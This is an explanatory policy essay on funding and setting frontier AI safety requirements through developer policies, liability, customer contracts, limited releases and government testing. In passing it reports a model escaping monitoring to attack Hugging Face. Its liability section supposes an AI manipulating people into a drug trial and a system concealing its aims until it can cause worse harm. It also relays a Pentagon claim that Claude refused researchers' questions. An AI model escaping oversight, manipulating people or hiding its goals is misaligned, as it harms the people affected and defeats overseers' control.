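| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
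| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on specific threats | The same argument to a higher standard, covering well-resourced groups |
| Having enough access and autonomy to sabotage important systems | Report on the models' capabilities and tendencies and on its monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
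| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment checks and published reports | A strong argument covering theft by states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on known weapons and sabotage. It does not predict that it will meet them for new weapons, and it says it cannot guarantee safety on its own once AI can automate research. The gap between what it promises and what it considers necessary is therefore widest for the more advanced capabilities.

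The automated-research threshold also shows how hard it is to draw these lines. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the use of AI in research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms normally combine to give a ninefold improvement each year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, which has proved difficult to define. The explanation is plausible, but the company that measures its distance from the threshold can also move it.

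Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the board's members, must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside experts must review the report only if the trustees ask for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

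GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks. Company rules can therefore serve as drafts for public ones.

Amodei hopes that competition between companies on safety will keep raising the standard, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "race to the top". He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. That is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. The hiring example is also Amodei's own account, and the practices that impress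 job candidates may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's first large pause followed an accident. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models on research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later suspended reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. By mid-November it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

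These decisions are good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work quickly without an order from a regulator, but weaker evidence that developers set adequate requirements in advance. OpenAI's rules had not prevented the attack, and only after it did the company extend monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models had tools. In August it said that it would also revise its Preparedness Framework. The pauses also do not show how long OpenAI would keep work stopped if a rival overtook it.

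Anthropic's delay of its next model is in one respect a better test, because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead.

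Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The company is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make the next generation more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work is good enough for training to start. The best evidence that the date did move is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its share sale, which mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, but the prospectus cannot show whether the extra weeks made the model safer. The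 post also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. The delay therefore did not interrupt sales, though the company may later lose a lead because of it.

Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If he is right, a developer accepted a commercial loss for the sake of caution, which we would not expect if developers cared only about winning the race. But the size of the loss is his own estimate, and one company's restraint is weak evidence of what a less cautious company would do.

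Over the same months Anthropic gave up its most important promise, made in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version allowed deployment if a model was still far from having the dangerous capabilities or already had the required protections. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while other developers continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

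Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both of which concern models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clearly no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

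Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI has a comparable escape clause. It may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The change shows that a company can remove its own rule before the rule becomes burdensome to follow. The public's protection then depends on the judgement of the company's leaders at the time, and outsiders cannot hold them to an earlier judgement. The change does not show that Anthropic became less careful. Anthropic (2026) says that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and nine months after dropping the commitment it did delay a model. GovAI thinks it better on balance for a company to be honest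 about its constraints than to maintain promises that it would not follow in practice.

In September 2026, at the White House's urging, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord pledging to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the steps as voluntary and the accord as a sign that no government regulation would follow for now. Competing companies can evidently agree on a list of good practices. But no court or agency can enforce the list, so the accord does not remove Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise, which was that rivals might not match it. The accord also lets each company decide what result is good enough.

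Two months later, the two developers that had paused most visibly were asking for more. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, complains that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. It also says that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It proposes shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company whose model reached a threshold would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further.

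Amodei goes further and wants the law to require testing by the government or by testers it has approved, and to let officials block training or release. Anthropic's own policy describes outside bodies that judge developers' safety arguments as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Both companies' support for such rules weakens the case for leaving each developer to set its own requirements, since neither now defends that as a lasting arrangement. But their support does not prove that the rules would work, because both have an interest in rules that slow their rivals.

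### Letting courts set the standard

Liability is a way to keep developers' money and expertise without relying on their promises. Negligence is the form that already applies to AI. A victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that proper care would have prevented the injury. Weil points out that courts usually ask whether the defendant skipped a well-established precaution. When the driver of a large car hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, and assumes that it was reasonable to make the trip in that car. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got round the model's safeguards and used it for a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers had doubted that the safeguards would hold. If established practice decides the case, developers still set much of the standard, because they create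 that practice.

Weil would have courts apply strict liability instead. Under this rule, someone who engages in an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, pays for the foreseeable harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. If courts treated frontier AI development the same way, nobody would have to specify the right precautions in advance. The developer would compare the cost of each precaution with the damages it might avoid, using knowledge that no regulator has. It might also decide to wait for better methods, a choice that negligence law rarely examines.

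Liability might make developers too cautious. Weil replies that it will slow them down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that society should want caution at that point. His reply works if developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. But if a model's discoveries also help people who never pay for it, a developer that is liable for all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit may hold back too much.

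Strict liability alone cannot deter harm larger than a company could pay for. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. Weil proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation, for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would add to their ordinary damages a sum for the risk that a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse.

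The right award for each near miss depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the earlier example, a model had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, so the expected harm was $50 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should expect ten, and awards of $5 billion each would make its expected payment equal the expected harm. If there are only ten for every catastrophe, the expected number is 0.1, and the award would have to be $500 billion. A developer able to pay at most $50 billion would then expect to pay only $5 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. For that developer, the method works fully only if there are at least 100 near misses for each catastrophe. Nobody knows the true ratio, and systems that hide their aims well would produce few warnings.

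The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event Weil had in mind, and a court would have to decide different questions about it under each rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Under negligence, the case could depend on whether such monitoring was already an established precaution. Under strict liability, that would not matter, and OpenAI would owe compensation if the court accepted that its work was abnormally dangerous. To award punitive damages, the court would also have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been, and Weil admits that methods for doing this still have to be developed.

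Developers have been more willing to accept negligence than strict liability. When California was debating SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, Anthropic proposed that a company should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough while AI safety remains an unsolved research problem, and that after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to sue in. In November 2026 Amodei asked legislators to preserve existing civil liability, so that a company that obeyed every AI regulation would still have to pay for damage if victims could prove that a lack of due care caused it.

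Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps. Nobody would be entitled to sue over AI-generated misinformation in an election, for example, and a court could not easily punish a company for publishing a model that helped careless rivals catch up. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs. Liability also does little for general alignment research, because rivals could use the results for free. Weil suggests funding that research through prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy.

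## The case for first customers paying and setting the requirements

People who favour first customers want them to insist on tests before signing a contract, and to pay for those tests as part of the price. Courts, by contrast, usually act after a model has done harm.

The customer's main advantage is that it knows what it will do with the model. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a software company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' clinical notes. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, so it may not think to test whether the model drops an allergy from a long record. The software company would probably think of that, but it cannot easily find weaknesses in the underlying model. A customer can therefore specify the results it needs in its own work, but it depends on the developer for evidence about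 the model's training.

Refusing to buy is also a quick sanction, because the buyer doesn't have to wait for a legislature to pass a law or a victim to prove negligence. But it works only if the buyer can manage without the model or find a comparable one, and if losing the sale would matter to the developer. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so buyers have few alternatives. A buyer that has already built its operations around one model has even less bargaining power, which is a good reason to set conditions early.

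When customers pay for safety work through the product's price, a customer who finds a test too expensive can stop requiring it. But when the developer fixes a flaw in the underlying model, other customers benefit too. How much safety work gets done depends on how the developer and its customers divide the savings.

### What deployers' fees pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer loses nothing directly, but it has a reason to prevent such accidents because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

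Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, n.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each deployer adds some safety training of its own, k.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

The developer's training helps every deployer, but it suits each one's business less well than training on the deployer's own data. Tsoy therefore counts an amount n of the developer's training as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a deployer adds an amount k of its own training, its total safety level is n^ρ + k. Beyond a total level of k_m, more training costs a deployer more than it saves, so each deployer adds only enough to reach that level: k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

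Suppose that a unit of training costs 1 and that accidents cost a deployer 36 divided by the safety level. Moving from level 5 to level 6 saves the deployer 1.2, which is worthwhile. Moving from 6 to 7 would save only 0.86, so the deployer stops at 6. There are ten deployers, and ρ is 0.5, so n^ρ is the square root of n. The deployers pay flat subscriptions, and the developer's bargaining power is 0.5, so it captures half of what each deployer gains from using the model. The first unit of n is free because it is the safety the model has before any extra training.

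| | What the developer chooses | What is best for the industry if deployers still train up to level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training, n | 6.25 | 25 |
| Safety level this gives each deployer | 2.5 | 5 |
| Training each deployer adds | 3.5 | 1 |
| Final safety level | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's spending | 5.25 | 24 |
| Spending by all ten deployers | 35 | 10 |
| Total spending | 40.25 | 34 |

Each deployer ends up equally safe in both columns, but the industry spends about 18% more than it needs to when the developer chooses for itself. At n = 6.25, another unit of the developer's training would save each deployer about 0.2, or 2 in total. The developer stops there because it would collect only half of that saving through higher fees, which just covers its cost. Increasing n to 25 would cost the developer another 18.75 and save the deployers 25. The deployers would pay for this as a group,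 but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has decided how much training to do.

A first customer could avoid the timing problem by agreeing to pay before training starts. But a single deployer would save only 2.5 if n rose to 25, so it would not pay the extra 18.75 alone. Several deployers would have to share the cost, and each would prefer that the others pay. Free-riding can therefore discourage customers from funding shared research, as it does developers.

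Buyers who use their bargaining power only to push down the price end up doing more of the safety work themselves. If they bargain so hard that the developer keeps only a tenth of the gains, it does no extra safety training, whereas a developer that keeps nine-tenths raises n to 20.25. To get more safety work from the developer, buyers have to make safety a condition of the deal.

Frontier developers often charge by the token, which also reduces how much of the benefit from safety training they capture, because it raises a deployer's cost for every sale and makes the deployer less competitive. If the deployers' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the developer in the example would cut n from 6.25 to about 4.1.

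Competition between the deployers, however, makes them more careful. When accidents raise one deployer's costs, its rivals take some of its business, gaining three-quarters of what it loses if their products are moderately similar. A deployer acting alone counts the whole loss and trains up to level 6. If the developer and all ten deployers maximised their joint profit, they would count only the quarter that rivals don't gain and stop at about 3.6. Deployers that jointly fund the developer's training could therefore make their products less safe if they also stopped competing on safety.

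Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk from the model, which covers smaller, more frequent errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Accidents count only if they harm the deployers through lost reputation or penalties. The model is therefore good evidence that customers have a reason to pay for everyday reliability, but not that they would pay to prevent a pandemic. It also assumes that the deployers are identical and that access to the AI does not let one drive the others out of business.

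### Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Rules and contracts can place safety duties on the developer, on the deployer or on both. In the clinical-notes example, the developer makes choices about training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. The software company is responsible for clinical validation, adapting the model, human review and watching for errors. The European Union's AI Act likewise sets different requirements for companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build applications on them.

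The deployer knows the use best and is the company the customer deals with, but if it carries all the duties, the developer might do less. The article in Fast Company Middle East describes a mathematical model of one developer and one deployer that its author built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. In this model, a weak requirement on the deployer alone, meaning a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, can make the final product less safe than no requirement. The deployer complies, and the developer, knowing that it will, cuts its own safety work by more than the deployer adds.

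A private customer's demands could have the same effect. If a hospital requires the software company to meet a standard but asks nothing about the underlying AI model, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the software company. Suitable requirements on both companies can prevent this, because each can then invest knowing that the other must do its share. In some versions of the economic model, such requirements raised both companies' earnings and gave consumers a safer product that performed better.

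Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the earlier finding that they do to a simpler treatment of costs and the lack of competition and bargaining. In the ten-deployer example, requiring every deployer to reach safety level 5 would change nothing, since all of them already reach 6. Requiring level 8 would make them safer, but each would have to add 2 units of training while the developer did no more than before, and total spending would rise from 40.25 to 60.25. Requiring the developer to do 25 units of training would leave safety at 6 and cut total spending to 34.

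No one has tested either model against data from AI companies, so it is unclear how often weak rules backfire. Both suggest, however, that a customer should consider how the developer will respond before placing all its demands on the deployer.

### Early users as testers

Some customers contribute to safety work by using a model before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Mythos model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes its purpose as learning about possible risks before wider deployment. OpenAI also restricted its preview of GPT-5.6 and released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

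Early users learn things from using a system that a laboratory test might miss, but early access alone does not let them set the requirements. Anthropic, for example, designed Glasswing itself.

Guerreiro and colleagues use a two-period model to work out when a limited release, or beta test, is worthwhile. In the first period, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or to a limited number of users. If the trial produces information about the system's harms, the developer can use it to decide whether to release the system in the second period. With more users, the developer is more likely to learn something, but the trial also causes more harm.

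Suppose that a million households would each pay $100 a year for an AI system, and that the harm per user, spread across the whole population, is equally likely to be $20 or $280. The expected harm is $150, so releasing the system to everyone would lose society an average of $50 per user. If a trial showed that the harm was $20, releasing the system the next year would gain society $80 per user. If the harm was $280, the developer could withdraw the system and prevent further losses. The information from the trial is therefore worth an average of $40 per household.

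Suppose also that the chance of getting this information is the square root of the share of households in the trial, which is one form the model allows. A trial with a share x of households costs society 50x dollars per household in the population and has an expected gain of 40√x dollars. The best share is 16%, or 160,000 households. At that size, the trial has a 40% chance of revealing how harmful the system is, and it costs $8 per household for an expected gain of $16.

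A profit-seeking developer would not run this trial. If it suffers only as much from the harm as an ordinary household, each sale brings in $100 and costs it a tiny fraction of a cent, so it would release the system to all million households immediately. In this model, a developer limits a release voluntarily only if it expects each sale to cost it more in harm than the price.

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that companies would deliberately restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They cite Anthropic's Glasswing as evidence that companies do. Anthropic may have feared unusually large losses to itself, or it may have cared about harm to others, which the developer in the paper's model does only to a limited extent. One voluntary trial shows that such releases can happen, but it gives no reason to expect them from every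 developer.

For this reason the paper recommends that when the expected harm is high, a regulator should require a limited trial, cap the number of users, and then decide whether to approve a full release. Charging the developer for harm afterwards works poorly if the developer is too optimistic, because it will underestimate what it will have to pay. The regulator could in theory adjust a tax in advance for each developer's optimism, but it can't see what a developer really believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce the tax. A cap on users avoids both problems, and it also works when a developer could not afford to pay for the harm.

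This conclusion depends on the regulator's beliefs about harm being correct. If the regulator is too pessimistic, a mandatory trial needlessly delays a useful product. It also depends on the trial revealing the effects of a full release. Trusted customers may be good at finding ordinary faults, but their behaviour reveals little about what criminals would do with the same system.

A limited release is most useful if the developer can reverse it. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everybody. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, which people can copy and keep using whatever the company decides. When a release is irreversible, learning from it has no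 value in the theoretical model, and the regulator's best policy is either to allow the release or to forbid it.

### Contracts and federal purchasing law

A contract can turn a customer's safety concerns into obligations for the developer. The clinical software company could ask the developer for its test results, require notice before the model changes, and reserve the right to cancel if a new version fails the company's own tests. These terms would cover safety work that the software company cannot do itself. They would not automatically protect anyone outside the contract, since the buyer may be the only one with the power or desire to enforce them.

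Developers can also set safety terms when they sell a model. Anthropic's terms of use, for example, restrict what customers may do with Claude. Such terms matter most when the danger comes from how the customer uses the model rather than from a fault in it.

Governments have purchasing powers that private customers lack. The US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts because of a security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the exclusion can also cover subcontractors. A defence contractor might therefore have to remove a developer's model from its government work even though the government never bought the model.

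The Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they have done so, until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Act gives officials a strong way to reject a supplier, but it does not set out what safety work a frontier developer must do to be acceptable. A first customer would have to specify that separately.

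### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Buyers have less reason to pay to prevent harm to people outside the sale than harm to themselves. This is the same externality that already weakens developers' incentives. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, customers pay less for a system they expect to harm them, but their beliefs about harm to others don't affect whether the developer releases it. A buyer may even want a safeguard removed if it protects outsiders but makes the product less useful to the buyer.

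A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how this can happen. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Department wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

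In February 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove those limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Al Jazeera. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The decision barred Claude from the Department's contracts and from contractors' work on them.

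The Department argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says that Anthropic's terms also prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. He argues that because weapons makers are part of the Department's supply chain, software they cannot use to make weapons is a risk to that chain. The limits he describes are considerably broader than the two uses at the centre of the negotiations.

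The Department also worries that the model could refuse to help during an operation and that people could die as a result. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. This weakens the evidence of an immediate danger, but a military that depends on a model still has a reason to know in advance what the model will refuse to do.

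Anthropic argues that the designation punishes it for its position on AI safety. In its request for another hearing, it says the ruling in the Department's favour gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials supported the company, telling the court that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Department disliked might lead to a designation. They also objected that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination.

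If the law effectively prohibits dangerous uses, a promise to stick to lawful purposes may be enough to protect outsiders, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide the limits. If AI makes possible surveillance or weapons that are harmful but still lawful, Anthropic's terms may be the only protection for people who have no say in the contract. The dispute is a reason not to assume that a powerful customer will demand more safety work, but it is only one case. A bank or hospital may want stronger safeguards because mistakes would hurt its own customers.

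The dispute also shows how much power a large buyer can have, and how hard it can be to stop buying. The $200 million contract would cover only about four days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors threatened much more business, and Anthropic claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, yet it has kept the restrictions. The military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In September, six months after the designation, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department was still moving its classified work to other systems.

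Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the Department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That designation rested on a law about the risk of an adversary compromising a national security system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. It held that FASCSA does not require hostile intent, and that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about safety. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA did require malicious intent.

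The California ruling did not lift the restrictions under FASCSA, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat them as still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Michael said the same day that the Department was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work and still considered Anthropic a risk.

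## The case for the state paying and setting the requirements

Unlike developers and their customers, a government can tax everyone who benefits from safer AI and impose the same rules on every developer in its jurisdiction at once. Its agencies also hold secret knowledge about weapons, and voters can remove the people who run it.

The power to tax matters most for research that anyone can use. In the earlier example, five developers refused to fund a method that cost 300, although it was worth 1,000 to everyone else. Taxpayers could pay the whole cost and still be 700 better off.

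The state can bind all developers at once, which matters because they are racing each other. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that analysed the letter the following month, points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. But the signatories' companies are free to slow down alone, so their appeal to the government suggests that many insiders do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

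To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know how such weapons work, and some of that knowledge is secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Energy Department's national laboratories, defence and intelligence agencies, health agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. It bases this approach on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The framework also covers loss of control, where the agencies' expertise would be less useful because developers have most of the experience.

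The democratic argument is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how much of it to accept. The Institute for Progress believes that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to move resources away from dangerous research across a whole industry. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But voters can hold officials to account only if they can find out what those officials knew and decided, and secrecy about weapons makes that harder.

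People who want the state to do more may want it to pay for research, test models itself, or set requirements that companies pay to meet. A government can do any of these without the others.

### Public money for research

Britain already funds general alignment research through the Alignment Project. For the United States, the Institute for Progress suggests that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, sign contracts directly with frontier developers. These contracts could subsidise computing power for the developers' alignment teams or help the developers adopt better monitoring. CAISSI would also work with industry to develop verification technology, the tools that let companies or countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. This work would include prototypes, hardware to test them on and a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropies would pay for prizes, and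 two federal research agencies would run their own programmes.

Public money is easier to justify for verification than for alignment research. A developer gains little from a device that could prove a foreign rival has stopped training unless the rival's government agrees to its use, and only governments can negotiate that. Developers already benefit from their own alignment teams' work, so a subsidy might pay for research they would have funded anyway, or free some of their computing power for making models more capable.

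### Government testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI both test frontier models, but neither has a legal right to demand access to them. Britain created AISI in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but has not passed a frontier AI law, so AISI tests only what developers agree to share. CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

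A request from the White House can be hard to refuse, as OpenAI found when officials told it to hold back GPT-5.6. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, in Transformer, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying that the administration now has a "de facto licensing regime for frontier AI". A developer has less protection under informal pressure than under a law, because the developer cannot read the requirements in advance or easily appeal.

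When one part of a government has access to an AI model, other parts may not. Weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend America's critical infrastructure, still could not use it, according to an earlier piece from the Institute for Progress. To prevent this, the think tank proposes making CAISSI the government's central source of AI expertise. CAISSI would test models and pass its analysis to the agencies that deal with disease, cyberattacks and financial stability.

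The two bodies differ more in staffing and openness. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and publishes many of its findings. It and other organisations reported cybersecurity incidents that were similar to the Hugging Face attack but less complex. The Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

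CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press does not describe a case of this happening, so its report is evidence of a risk rather than of interference. But because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did change its results.

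Trump's new Super Intelligence Force adds to the concern. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, has publicly defended the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic, so an official in a dispute with one developer is helping to coordinate policy towards all of them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy over privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

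Others think working closely with the White House could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The Institute for Progress wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, but also insists that it be autonomous. A testing body needs enough access to decision-makers for its warnings to reach them, and enough independence to give warnings they dislike. AISI has not fully solved this problem either, since it belongs to the department that promotes Britain's technology industry.

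In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have established CAISSI in law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its present funding. Legal status would have made the centre harder to abolish, but its director would still have been appointed by a member of the president's cabinet, the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A legal duty to publish test results by a fixed date would probably protect the centre's findings better.

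Money would also help with the shortage of expertise. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI plan involve the Commerce Department, which it expects to struggle to find the broad and deep knowledge they require. The Institute for Progress proposes giving CAISSI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside frontier developers. It thinks managing a response to fully automated AI research would take far more.

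The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government should license private evaluators instead of running the tests itself, because adequate tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but nobody can say how much testing shows that it is safe. Licensing would draw investment and talent into working this out. As an example of what is missing, the Associated Press cites Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents. He says that older methods checked only whether an agent ended up booking the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

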